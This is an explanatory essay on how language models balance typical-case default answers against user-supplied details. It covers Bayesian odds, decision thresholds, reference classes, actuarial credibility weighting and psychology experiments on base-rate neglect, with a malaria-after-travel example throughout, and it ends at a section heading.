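# Typical-Case Defaults and Case-Specific Evidence in Language Model Answers

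## The two errors and the terms needed to discuss them

A language model's default answer is the answer it gives when it treats a case as typical. Most cases are typical, so the default answer is usually a good one. But users often add details about themselves or their circumstances. Some of these details change which answer is best, and others only seem to. Long before language models existed, doctors, statisticians and psychologists worked on the same problem of how much weight to give the particulars of a case relative to what is usual in cases of its kind.

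Suppose a user tells a chatbot about two days of fever, headache and aching muscles, and asks what to do. The default answer is that the likely cause is a passing viral infection, and that the user should rest, drink plenty and see a doctor if the fever lasts or gets worse. Now suppose the message also mentions that the user came home ten days ago from a week in Limpopo, in the far north of South Africa, where malaria is endemic. *Post-Travel Evaluation of the Ill Traveler*, a chapter by Huits, Hamer and Libman in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's travel handbook for clinicians, advises ruling out malaria in every patient who develops a fever after returning from an endemic area. *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes most malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, usually takes 6 to 30 days to cause symptoms, and the illness is a medical emergency. The best answer is then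 that the user should get a malaria test that day.

If the user had instead spent the whole week in Cape Town, the default answer should more or less stand, because malaria is not endemic there. This is so even though the country, the long flight and the fever are the same, and many readers in Europe or North America would find the detail just as striking. The trip may still matter in smaller ways. For instance, influenza peaks in the Southern Hemisphere during the northern summer, but for most people flu calls for much the same advice as the default.

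A model can make two errors on this pair. It can keep the default answer despite a decisive detail and tell the traveler from Limpopo to rest and wait, or it can abandon the default because of a weak detail and send the traveler from Cape Town to an emergency department to ask about malaria. The first error is worse here, since a missed case of malaria can kill, while a needless test mostly wastes an evening. In other subjects, the second error does more harm.

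The two errors need to be studied together because a simple fix for either one makes the other worse. Training a model to react more strongly to whatever users mention would cause fewer failures of the Limpopo kind and more of the Cape Town kind. A model that gave everyone the default answer would never overreact, but it would be useless to anyone whose case was unusual.

### Base rates, priors and overrides

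A base rate is how often something is true in a given group, called the reference class, before one considers the details of a particular case. Among all adults with a fever in a country without malaria, the base rate of malaria is tiny. Among people with a fever who have just returned from Africa, it is far higher, and malaria is the most common diagnosis. Among those returning from Asia, the most common diagnosis is dengue.

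Every case belongs to many reference classes. The feverish user is an adult with a fever, a person with a fever after a long flight, a visitor to South Africa, and a visitor to Limpopo in a particular season. Each of these groups has its own base rate, and no general rule determines which one to use. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but usually has fewer records. For malaria, the narrower class is worth using. Huits and colleagues note that a doctor may need to know where within a country a patient traveled, and they give South Africa as an example.

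A prior is the probability one gives to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability one gives it afterward. Doctors often call the prior for a test the "pre-test probability". People often use a base rate, which describes a group, as their prior for a claim about a particular case. A posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. For example, the probability of malaria after one learns about Limpopo is the posterior for the place name and the prior for the blood test. How far the evidence should move a prior depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is when the claim is true than when it is false.

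To override the default is to give a different answer because of a detail of the case. A detail is decisive if it is strong enough to change which answer is best, and not just the probabilities. In the malaria example, a test can be the best advice even if malaria isn't the most likely explanation. Tick-borne rickettsial infection is the main cause of fever in southern Africa, but malaria can kill within days, so even a modest probability of it justifies a test. Now suppose the traveler from Limpopo adds that they took their antimalarial tablets every day. This substantially lowers the probability of malaria, but it isn't decisive, because Huits and colleagues recommend testing whatever tablets the patient took.

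Another way to look at overrides suits language models particularly well, because so many people send them similar messages. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. The reply then looks more like a policy than an individual choice, and the best reply is the one that does best across everyone who might plausibly have written the message. Statisticians would call these senders a reference class. A message that mentions Limpopo comes from a different and much smaller group of senders than one that mentions only a fever. On this view, an override is the right policy for that smaller group rather than an exception to the policy.

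### Where a model's defaults come from

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. They first produce a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a passage, and training adjusts it until those probabilities fit a very large body of writing. The model thus learns to predict whatever usually follows a given kind of passage in that writing.

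*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) puts this in terms of counts. Take a "key", such as an entity or action that a prompt names, and a "task" that may go with it. If $C(k)$ is the number of times any task occurs together with key $k$ in the training text, and $c_t(k)$ is the number of times task $t$ does, then the model starts with a prior of roughly

$$\pi(t \mid k) = \frac{c_t(k)}{C(k)}.$$

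The same idea applies to the fever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 970 out of 1,000 passages about fever and muscle aches go on to describe ordinary viral illness and 30 go on to describe malaria. The prior for the ordinary reading is then 0.97. A base model does not keep a table of such counts, and the formula is only a simplified description of what it has learned. Its predictions also depend on the rest of the passage, so the word "Limpopo" should shift them. But the training text contains few examples of any particular unusual combination of details, and many of the common pattern.

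Frequencies in text also differ from frequencies in the world, because people leave out what their readers would assume anyway. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that "yellow banana" is a less likely phrase than "green banana", because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A default based on text may therefore reflect what people find worth writing down, which can differ a good deal from the true base rate.

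The second stage is post-training, in which developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers, on human preferences between answers, or on other rewards. A common method scores each answer with a reward and pushes the model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal outcome of this process. For a request $x$ and a possible answer $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$,

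$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Each answer's probability is its probability under the base model times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers sum to one. The larger $\beta$ is, the further the reward can move these probabilities from the base model's.

This can quickly turn a preference into a near certainty, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the base model answers the bare fever message with plain advice to rest with probability 0.6, and with a reply that first asks about recent travel with probability 0.4. If the plain advice earns a reward just 0.1 higher, its probability rises to about 0.80 when $\beta$ is 10 and to more than 0.99 when $\beta$ is 50. If the travel question earns the extra 0.1 instead, its probability rises to about 0.64 and 0.99.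 The finished assistant's default thus depends on how common each reply was in the text, which reply earned more reward, and how strongly training weighted the reward. Human raters who prefer familiar text to equally good unfamiliar text (typicality bias) shift the reward toward the usual answer. This can contribute to mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few answers when many would be acceptable.

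Some defaults are also deliberate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points", a best guess for when the user or developer has stated no preference. In the constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues likewise want default behaviors to be the best ones in the context "absent other information". Both documents deal more with manner and permissions than with matters of fact like the cause of a fever, but the same logic applies to both, since a default holds until better information replaces it. OpenAI adds that some defaults should be harder to override than others. Tone and style may shift on a hint from the conversation, while truthfulness and objectivity should give way only to an explicit instruction.

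### Three situations that look alike

A chatbot may give a stock reply that serves the user badly for at least three different reasons, which are easily mistaken for a single fault, relying too much on the typical case. A remedy for one may not help with the others, or may do harm.

In the simplest case, the user gives a detail and the model ignores it, as when the traveler wrote "Limpopo" and was advised to rest. Dierking and colleagues give the more everyday example of an assistant that may reasonably suggest a recipe with animal products by default, but should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. Asking a question would not help here, since the answer is already in the conversation and the model needs to make better use of it. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability in-context steerability and describes it in terms of priors and posteriors.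 The model has to start with many possibilities open, then use the information in the prompt, with the right weight, to move toward some of them. One of the paper's examples is writing an email in a particular user's style. Improving this ability mainly requires training, though clearer prompts may help with a given model.

A strong default does not prove that a model has this fault. Dierking and colleagues point out that a model may favor one perspective when the prompt is neutral and still follow any other perspective on request. Testing a model only with neutral prompts shows what its default is, but not how easily a detail overrides it.

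The problem is different when the user leaves out a detail and the model has to assume it. If the user says only that they have just come back from South Africa, even a careful reading won't show whether they went to Limpopo or Cape Town. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the right answer depends on. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls a query ambiguous when more than one valid answer is consistent with it. For example, a question about employees' "seniority" could refer to age, rank or joining date. In such cases the model should either ask for the missing detail or state what it is assuming. For questions about tax or labor law that name no country, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) recommends that the system ask where the user is and that, if it first gives an answer under a single country's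 rules, it state that scope at the start. Answering questions takes the user time, so a model should not ask about everything. In the fever example, it can ask where the user went and, in the same reply, tell them to get a malaria test today if the trip included Limpopo or the other affected areas.

In the remaining situation, many answers are acceptable but the model always gives the same one. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers every request for a joke with a knock-knock joke. No single reply is wrong, and the fault appears only over repeated requests or across many users. The remedy is more variety, which developers can try to get by changing the model's training or the way they draw answers from it.

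However, variety helps only when a question has more than one correct answer. Jain and colleagues contrast a request to name one Spanish-speaking country, which has many correct answers, with the question of which Spanish-speaking country is largest, which has one. A model that varied its answer to the second question would sometimes be wrong.

Whether a request is underspecified or simply has many acceptable answers can depend on who is asking. In Dutta and colleagues' framework, each user cares about a certain set of specifications, and any reasonable assumption will do for the rest. Two people may ask for a short story in identical words and name no setting. One would be happy with any setting and could only object to getting the same harbor town every time. The other is writing for a class on the Arctic and forgot to mention it. This person needs the model to ask about the setting, since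 ten stories set in different warm countries would not help.

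## Working out how far a detail should move the answer

How far a detail should move an answer is partly a matter of arithmetic, and the calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class for the case.
2. State the base rate of the claim in that class.
3. Estimate the likelihood ratio of the detail.
4. Turn the base rate into odds and multiply them by the likelihood ratio.
5. Compare the resulting probability with the threshold for acting, which is the probability above which acting on the claim does more good than harm.

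The multiplication is easy, but choosing the reference class and estimating the likelihood ratio take most of the judgment, and good figures for them often don't exist. Even rough estimates can be enough to tell whether a detail comes close to changing the answer.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and a probability of 50% to odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes a probability, takes its simplest form in odds. As *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (2025) puts it for medical tests, the posterior odds of a disease are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For any claim $H$ and detail $D$,

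$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(\text{not } H \mid D)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

To turn odds of $o$ back into a probability, divide $o$ by $1 + o$.

Suppose one in ten patients at a clinic has brain damage, and a certain sign appears in 10% of the brain-damaged patients and 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the prior odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. Counting patients gives the same result. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have brain damage and 10 of those show the sign, while 45 of the other 900 also show it. So 10 of the 55 patients with the sign have brain damage, which is 2/11.

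Suppose a condition affects 1% of people, and a detail is 20 times as common among those who have it as among those who don't. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. This detail is far stronger evidence than the sign in the clinic, but the base rate is much lower, so the resulting probability is nearly the same.

Only a detail's likelihood ratio determines how far it should move the answer, however common or striking the detail is. If 90% of people with a condition report tiredness and 90% of people without it do too, tiredness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the answer. A rare detail is just as uninformative if it is equally rare in both groups.

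Researchers usually calculate a medical test's likelihood ratios from its published sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative one. The test in *Diagnostic tests performance indices* has ratios of 10.3 and 0.3, so either result is informative. But the absence of the sign in the clinic has a ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which lowers the probability of brain damage only from 10% to 9.5%.

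*Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* includes a rough guide to reading these ratios. The increase in probability is minimal for ratios between 1 and 2, small from 2 to 5, moderate from 5 to 10, and "large and often conclusive" above 10. The last label can mislead, since a ratio of 20 raised the probability of the 1% condition to only 17%. The guide describes the size of the change, but the final probability also depends on the starting one.

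Most details that users mention have no published likelihood ratio. One can still estimate how many of 100 people with the condition would have the detail, and how many of 100 people without the condition would, and then check whether the answer would stay the same if those estimates were off by a wide margin.

### The threshold for acting

At 17%, the condition is probably absent. Whether the user should get checked is a separate question, because it also depends on what each mistake costs. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the standard formula, which they credit to Pauker and Kassirer. Let $B$ be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and $H$ the net harm of treating someone who doesn't (here $H$ is a harm, not a claim). If the probability of disease is $p$, treatment brings an expected benefit of $pB$ and an expected harm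 of $(1-p)H$. The two are equal at the threshold

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}.$$

The same formula works for a check, a warning or any other action that helps if the claim is true and does some harm if it is false. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless check, then $B/H = 9$ and the threshold is 10%. Checking is therefore right in both examples above, even though the condition remains unlikely. Of every 119 people with the detail in the second example, 20 have the condition and 99 do not. Checking all of them leads to 99 needless checks, while checking none leads to 20 misses, which are as bad as 180 needless checks.

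A good answer therefore tells such a user that they probably don't have the condition but should get checked anyway. A model could go wrong by telling the user that they probably have it, or by reasoning that they don't need to get checked because they probably don't have it.

The formula also shows how strong a detail has to be to be decisive, which depends on the base rate and the stakes. The threshold odds are $H/B$, so the likelihood ratio must exceed $H/B$ divided by the prior odds. For the 1% condition this is (1/9) ÷ (1/99), or 11. The advice is the same whether the true ratio is 15 or 40, so there is no need to know which it is. In the clinic, the base rate of 10% is already at the threshold, so any ratio above 1 is decisive. A weak sign with a ratio of 2 is therefore enough in the clinic, while a much stronger detail with a ratio of 10 would not be enough for the 1% condition.

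The decision hardly matters when the probability is close to the threshold. A clinic patient without the sign has a 9.5% probability of brain damage, which is just too low to justify the check, but the expected loss from checking anyway is tiny. Errors far from the threshold should count more against a model.

People also differ in how much they mind each outcome. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this by setting the threshold at the harm of treatment, multiplied by how heavily the patient weighs that harm relative to the disease, and divided by the harm that treatment would prevent in someone with the disease. Suppose that treatment seriously harms 2% of those who take it, that the untreated disease seriously harms 40% of those who have it, and that treatment halves this risk. For a patient who minds both harms equally, the threshold is 0.02/(0.5 × 0.4), or 10%. For one who minds the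 harm of treatment twice as much, it is 20%. If the probability of disease is 17%, the first patient should accept treatment and the second should decline it, even though they agree on all the facts. A chatbot can give the probability and explain the tradeoff, but without information about how the patient weighs the harms, it can't always determine which choice is right.

The formula assumes that the stakes stay the same whatever the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the very event that treatment is meant to prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot. For these cases, they take the underlying condition as certain and ask whether the risk of the event is high enough to justify treatment. If treatment halves the risk and carries the same 2% harm, it is worthwhile once the risk of a new clot exceeds 4%. They also report that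 the model's thresholds have often seemed implausibly far from those doctors use. They suggest that this is partly because people do not always maximize expected benefit, and partly because others have applied the formula to cases it doesn't fit.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derive two thresholds, rather than one, for cases where a test is available. Below the lower threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. Testing is worthwhile only between them, where the result could change what the doctor does. A chatbot's clarifying question works much like a test, and the more effort it takes the user to answer, the narrower the range in which it is worth asking.

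### The reference class problem

Both worked examples assumed a base rate, but a real case, like that of the feverish traveler, belongs to many reference classes with different rates. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a problem for frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies in groups. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of the other main views, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, face their own form of the problem. Even if the prior is a matter of opinion, one still has to decide which cases to base that opinion on.

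Choosing the narrowest group that fits a case can leave very few members to compare it with. Whitney (1918), in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, an early paper on setting insurance premiums, pointed out that three characteristics with five possible values each produce 125 classes. An insurer with 10,000 records would then have an average of 80 per class. Two more such characteristics would make 3,125 classes with about three records each.

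A rate from three records, or even from 20, is mostly noise. If 300 of 10,000 people in a broad class have a condition, the true rate is very likely within about a third of a percentage point of 3%. If 2 of the 20 people in a narrow class have it, the observed rate is 10%, but the data are reasonably compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

It helps to narrow the class only by details that plausibly change the rate. For malaria, that includes a recent return from Limpopo but not the length of the flight. It also helps to check whether several reasonable classes lead to the same advice. If the probability is above the threshold in all of them, there is no need to decide which is best.

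### Weighing the individual record against the group

Actuaries instead use both the broad class and the narrow one. Whitney's example is a machine shop that wants insurance against injuries to its workers. Without other information, it should pay the average rate for machine shops. But the shop has its own accident record, which may be better or worse than average. Whitney thought the insurer could safely rely almost wholly on this record for a very large shop, and almost wholly on the class for a small one. If every shop were typical of its class, the class rate would be right for all of them, because any difference between their records would be luck.

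The modern version of Whitney's solution is credibility theory. Open Actuarial Texts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the estimate as

$$\text{estimate} = Z\bar{x} + (1 - Z)\mu, \qquad Z = \frac{n}{n + k},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of $n$ observations of the individual, $\mu$ is the average for the group, and $Z$ is the weight on the individual's own record. The constant $k$ is a ratio of two variances. Its numerator measures how much one individual's results vary from one occasion to the next. Its denominator measures how much individuals differ from each other in their true, long-run averages. One can also read $k$ as a number of observations, since an individual's record gets exactly half the weight when $n$ equals $k$.

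For example, suppose home cooks take an average of 30 minutes to make a weeknight dinner. A user says their last five dinners took an average of 50 minutes, and asks how long to allow for the next one. If $k$ is 5, then $Z$ is 5/(5 + 5), or one half, and the estimate is 40 minutes. If the user had reported only one dinner of 50 minutes, $Z$ would be 1/6 and the estimate about 33 minutes. With 20 dinners averaging 50 minutes, the estimate would be 46 minutes.

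The value of $k$ matters as much as the number of dinners. $k$ could be 5 if each cook's times have a variance of 500 (a standard deviation of about 22 minutes) and cooks' true averages have a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 minutes). If the variance of cooks' averages were only 20, $k$ would be 25 and the estimate would fall to about 33 minutes, because five slow dinners would look more like bad luck than a slow cook. If the variance of cooks' averages stayed at 100 but each cook's times also had a variance of only 100, $k$ would be 1 and the estimate would rise to about 47 minutes.

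So the right weight for the user's experience depends on facts about other people. Bühlmann (1966), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, called it "most remarkable" that methods for rating an individual on their own record make sense only if one considers the make-up of the whole group. Whether a user's own five dinners should count for more than strangers' averages, as the user may feel they should, depends on how much the strangers differ from one another.

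Bühlmann's paper also describes a practical scheme of this kind, the Swiss car insurance tariff of 1963. New owners started at grade 9 and paid the basic premium, which served as the default. They moved up three grades for each accident and down one for each year without an accident. Drivers in grades 7 to 12 all paid the same premium, so a single accident in the first year left it unchanged. A second accident the next year took the driver to grade 15 and raised the premium by 40%.

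Credibility weighting also eases the reference class problem, because the "individual" in the formula can be a narrow class and the "group" a broad one. Open Actuarial Texts describes this use for insurance classes with few records. In the earlier example, the narrow class had a rate of 10% in 20 cases and the broad class a rate of 3%. If $k$ is 100, the narrow class gets a weight of 20/120 and the combined estimate is about 4.2%. One still has to choose the broad class and a value for $k$. Actuaries estimate $k$ from data where they can, but Whitney left it to judgment, and Open Actuarial Texts notes that this still happens. A smaller $k$ makes the estimate respond faster to the individual's record but also makes it less stable.

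The credibility formula is closely related to Bayes' rule, and in some standard models, including one for estimating the rate of a yes-or-no event, its estimate exactly equals the Bayesian posterior average. But the formula is meant for repeated, noisy observations of the same quantity. It should not reduce the weight given to a broken-leg cue, a single rare fact that plainly defeats the usual prediction. If the user's oven has just stopped working, for example, the answer should not average that fact with the typical case of a working oven.

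### Details that overlap

Users usually mention several details, and it is tempting to multiply the likelihood ratios of all of them. This is correct only if the details are independent of each other, both among people for whom the claim is true and among people for whom it is false. Otherwise, the ratio for each new detail has to come from people who already have the earlier ones:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR(D_1) \times LR(D_2 \mid D_1).$$

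In the example of the 1% condition and the detail with a ratio of 20, the user might also mention a second detail that, taken alone, has a ratio of 20. Multiplying by both ratios gives odds of 400 to 99, or a probability of about 80%. But if the two details nearly always occur together, as a high temperature and feeling hot do, the second adds almost nothing and the probability should stay near 17%. If, among people with the first detail, the second is still twice as common in those with the condition as in those without it, the probability is about 29%. A long message can describe one underlying fact in four ways, and a reader who counts it four times will be far too confident.

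A subtler version of this mistake is common in medicine. Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025), in *The information mismatch, and how to fix it*, describe a patient with a swollen calf who may have a blood clot in the leg. A doctor first uses the Wells score to estimate the probability of a clot from symptoms and medical history, then orders an ultrasound and updates that probability using the test's published sensitivity and specificity. The first probability reflects the patient's swelling, cancer history and so on, but the figures for the test are averages over many kinds of patients. Combining them is valid only if, among people with a clot and among people without one, the scan result doesn't depend on these details. Weisenthal and Chowdhry think this is unlikely, because a more severe clot tends to cause more swelling and is also easier to see on a scan.

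This mistake can make a doctor trust a test result too little as well as too much. Suppose the prior probability of a clot is 50%, the published sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 95%. A negative scan then lowers the probability to about 9.5%. If sensitivity is really 97% in patients with this much swelling, the correct figure is about 3%, and a doctor who used the published sensitivity would overestimate the risk.

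Weisenthal and Chowdhry suggest that researchers either report test accuracy separately for different kinds of patients, or skip the multiplication and estimate the final probability directly from all the details together. The second approach does not assume independence, but it needs records of many patients with similar combinations of details, which brings back the problem of small classes. They add that language models also appear to assume test accuracy is the same for everyone, though their evidence, on ChatGPT, dates from 2023.

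A detail can also enter the calculation twice, once through the reference class and again through a likelihood ratio. If the base rate comes from people who have returned from Limpopo, it already accounts for the trip, and multiplying by a likelihood ratio for "Limpopo" would count the trip again.

### Who sends the message, and why they mention the detail

People who ask about a problem are not a random sample of the people who could have it. Lam, Hwang and Mounsey, in *Tips and tools to help refine your approach to chest pain*, report that acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, causes 5.1% of chest pain cases in emergency departments and 1.5% to 3.1% in ambulatory care. This difference can change the advice. Suppose a patient mentions a detail with a likelihood ratio of 5, and the threshold for further checks is 10%. Starting from 5.1%, the probability rises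 to about 21%, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1.5%, it rises only to about 7%. People who describe chest pain to a chatbot may differ from both groups. Some of the sickest will have called an ambulance instead, while others may be asking because they can't easily see a doctor, so it isn't clear which of these figures is closer to theirs.

Records have a similar bias. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied the electronic records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthetic care. Compared with patients in the healthiest class of a standard scale, the much sicker patients in class 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory results and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A researcher who kept only patients with plenty of data would therefore get an unusually sick group, and its base rates would be too high for most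 people who ask a question.

Selection also affects the details themselves. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, point out that being told something can carry more information than the mere fact that it is true. What a true statement implies can therefore depend on how the speaker chooses what to say. One of their examples is an old puzzle about three prisoners, $a$, $b$ and $c$, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner $a$, whose chance of survival is 1/3, asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names $b$. Whether this changes $a$'s chance depends on how the jailer chooses. If $c$ will be spared, the jailer has to name $b$. If $a$ will be spared, the jailer could name either. A jailer who picks at random in that case is half as likely to name $b$ as when $c$ will be spared, so $a$'s chance is still 1/3. If the jailer always names $b$ when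 possible, $a$'s chance rises to 1/2.

Treating a message as only the fact it states works only if the message was equally likely in every situation that fits the fact. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition holds rather rarely. When a user truthfully mentions a detail, the correction is to multiply the detail's ordinary likelihood ratio by a second ratio, which is the probability that people with the detail mention it if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they mention it if the claim is false.

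This can make a weak detail much stronger. In the clinic, the sign had a ratio of 2 and raised the probability of brain damage to 18%. That figure applies when a doctor checks every patient for the sign. Suppose instead that patients report the sign themselves. Those with brain damage who have it mention it 60% of the time, perhaps because it appeared with their other symptoms, while others who have it mention it 20% of the time. The report has a ratio of 2 × 3, or 6, and raises the probability to 40%.

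A model should often give a detail more weight when the user volunteers it than when it comes from a standard form or a stored profile, because the user may have noticed a connection that the model can't detect. But people also mention details because they are anxious or because the details seem striking. If worried travelers would mention a trip to Cape Town whether or not it was related to their fever, their mentioning it gives the model no evidence beyond the trip itself.

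The share of people who would mention a detail is usually even harder to estimate than the likelihood ratio. Ideally, we would collect past messages that mentioned the detail, find out how each case turned out, and take the base rate directly from them. That base rate would already include both kinds of selection and need no correction. But people seldom tell a chatbot how their case turned out, such as the result of a malaria test it recommended.

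## What the experiments on base-rate neglect show

Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have compared people's judgments with the answers that Bayes' rule gives. Their best-known finding is base-rate neglect, the tendency to give the base rate too little weight once people know some details of a case. Later experiments found that neglect depends a great deal on the wording of the problem, and critics have argued that some of it isn't a mistake.

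### Lawyers, engineers and taxicabs

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that a panel had written short personality sketches of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that it was 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five sketches, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated how likely each man was to be an engineer. One of the men, Jack, was careful and conservative, took no interest in politics, and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

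No one knows the likelihood ratio of a sketch like this, but it is the same for both groups. Their posterior odds should therefore differ by the same factor as their prior odds, which is (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. If the first group gives a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should give him 84%. The groups' actual answers, averaged across the sketches, were 50% and 55%.

The participants knew how to use a base rate. When they were told nothing about a man, the two groups answered 30% and 70%. They also read about Dick, a married man of 30 with no children, who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this sketch to be useless for guessing his profession, so the answers should have stayed at 30% and 70%, but the median in both groups was 50%.

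Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge probability by how closely a description resembles their idea of a group, and resemblance doesn't depend on the group's size. In another of their experiments, 114 graduate students in psychology read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and unsociable student with a taste for puns. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group of participants had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. The graduate students relied on the sketch even though it supposedly came from projective tests, in which psychologists interpret a person's responses to vague images, and they expected predictions based on such tests to be right only 23% of the time.

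Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, discuss a problem in which a cab causes an accident at night and drives off. In this city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests under the same conditions show that the witness identifies each color correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, so the posterior odds are

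$$\frac{15}{85} \times \frac{80}{20} = \frac{12}{17},$$

which is a probability of 12/29, or about 41%. Despite the witness, the cab was probably Green. But the median answer, and the most common one, is typically 80%, which is simply the accuracy of the witness. When the experimenters left the witness out, almost everyone answered 15%.

People with medical training can also neglect base rates. Tversky and Kahneman also report a study of 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard Medical School. Participants considered a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a test that comes back positive for 5% of those without it. If the test catches every case, a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Almost half of the participants said 95%, and only 11 gave the right answer.

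### Why people set the base rate aside

Resemblance can't explain the answers to the cab problem, which involves no stereotype. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, proposes that people rank pieces of information by how relevant they seem, combine those that seem equally relevant, and ignore the rest.

In one version of the cab problem, a witness who is right 80% of the time said the cab was the rarer color, and another who is right 70% of the time said it was the common one. Taken alone, the two reports suggest probabilities of 80% and 30% for the rarer color. Of 27 participants, 14 answered 55%, halfway between the two, and all but one of the others gave answers close to that. So people can combine two uncertain reports, but these participants left out the base rate, which brings the correct answer down to about 23% if the witnesses' errors are independent.

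Bar-Hillel then replaced the witness with an injured pedestrian who had heard an intercom inside the cab but had not seen its color. Intercoms were installed in 80% of the rarer cabs and 20% of the common ones, so the likelihood ratio was still 4 and the correct answer still 41%. This time the median answer was 48%. The proportion of cabs with intercoms seems no more specific to this cab than the number of cabs of each color, so participants used both.

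People also use a base rate more when it suggests a cause. Tversky and Kahneman tried a version in which the two companies were the same size but Green cabs had 85% of the accidents. The median answer fell from 80% to 60%, presumably because participants concluded that Green drivers were reckless. This version arguably provides a better base rate than the original, though Tversky and Kahneman treat the two as equivalent. The share of cabs is the right prior only if cabs of both colors are equally likely to have accidents. If each Blue cab were twice as likely as each Green one to have an accident, the answer to the original problem would be 59%. But an answer of 80% would require each Blue cab to be nearly six times as likely, and nothing in the problem suggests that. The participants who heard about the intercom also used the share of cabs without difficulty.

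### When worthless details weaken a good judgment

Irrelevant details can also make people give too little weight to relevant evidence, which psychologists call the dilution effect. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes earlier experiments in which people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours the student studied each week, either 3 or 31. People drew strong conclusions from this fact alone. When the experimenters added details that other participants had judged irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, the predictions moved back toward the average. An irrelevant detail has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not have affected the predictions.

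Tetlock and Boettger tested whether people are more careful when they have to defend their answers. They studied 160 undergraduates, some of whom expected to justify their predictions to others. Irrelevant details moderated these students' predictions more than the other students', and additional relevant details also affected them more strongly. Expecting to justify their predictions led them to use more of the information they had, but it didn't make them better at telling which parts were useful.

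Averaging would produce this pattern. In another of Bar-Hillel's cab problems, both witnesses named the rarer color, and 24 of 29 participants answered 75%, halfway between the witnesses' accuracy rates of 80% and 70%. They were less confident than people typically are after hearing only the better witness, although a second witness who agrees should raise the probability. Someone who averages will treat an irrelevant detail as evidence for a middling answer, much as both groups moved to 50% after reading about Dick. But results with uninformative sketches vary. Tversky and Kahneman cite one study in which people relied entirely on the base rate, and say that most studies found something between that and ignoring it.

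Part of the effect may come from ordinary habits of conversation. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that people usually assume what they are told is relevant. That assumption is often sensible in conversation, but it misleads people when an experimenter adds irrelevant details.

Peters and Rothbart found in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that irrelevant details can move a judgment toward the average or away from it, depending on how typical the details are of the category. Details that make a student seem less like a typical hard worker weaken the prediction of good grades, while details that fit the type can strengthen it. Both changes are errors if the details don't predict grades.

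### Is neglect always a mistake?

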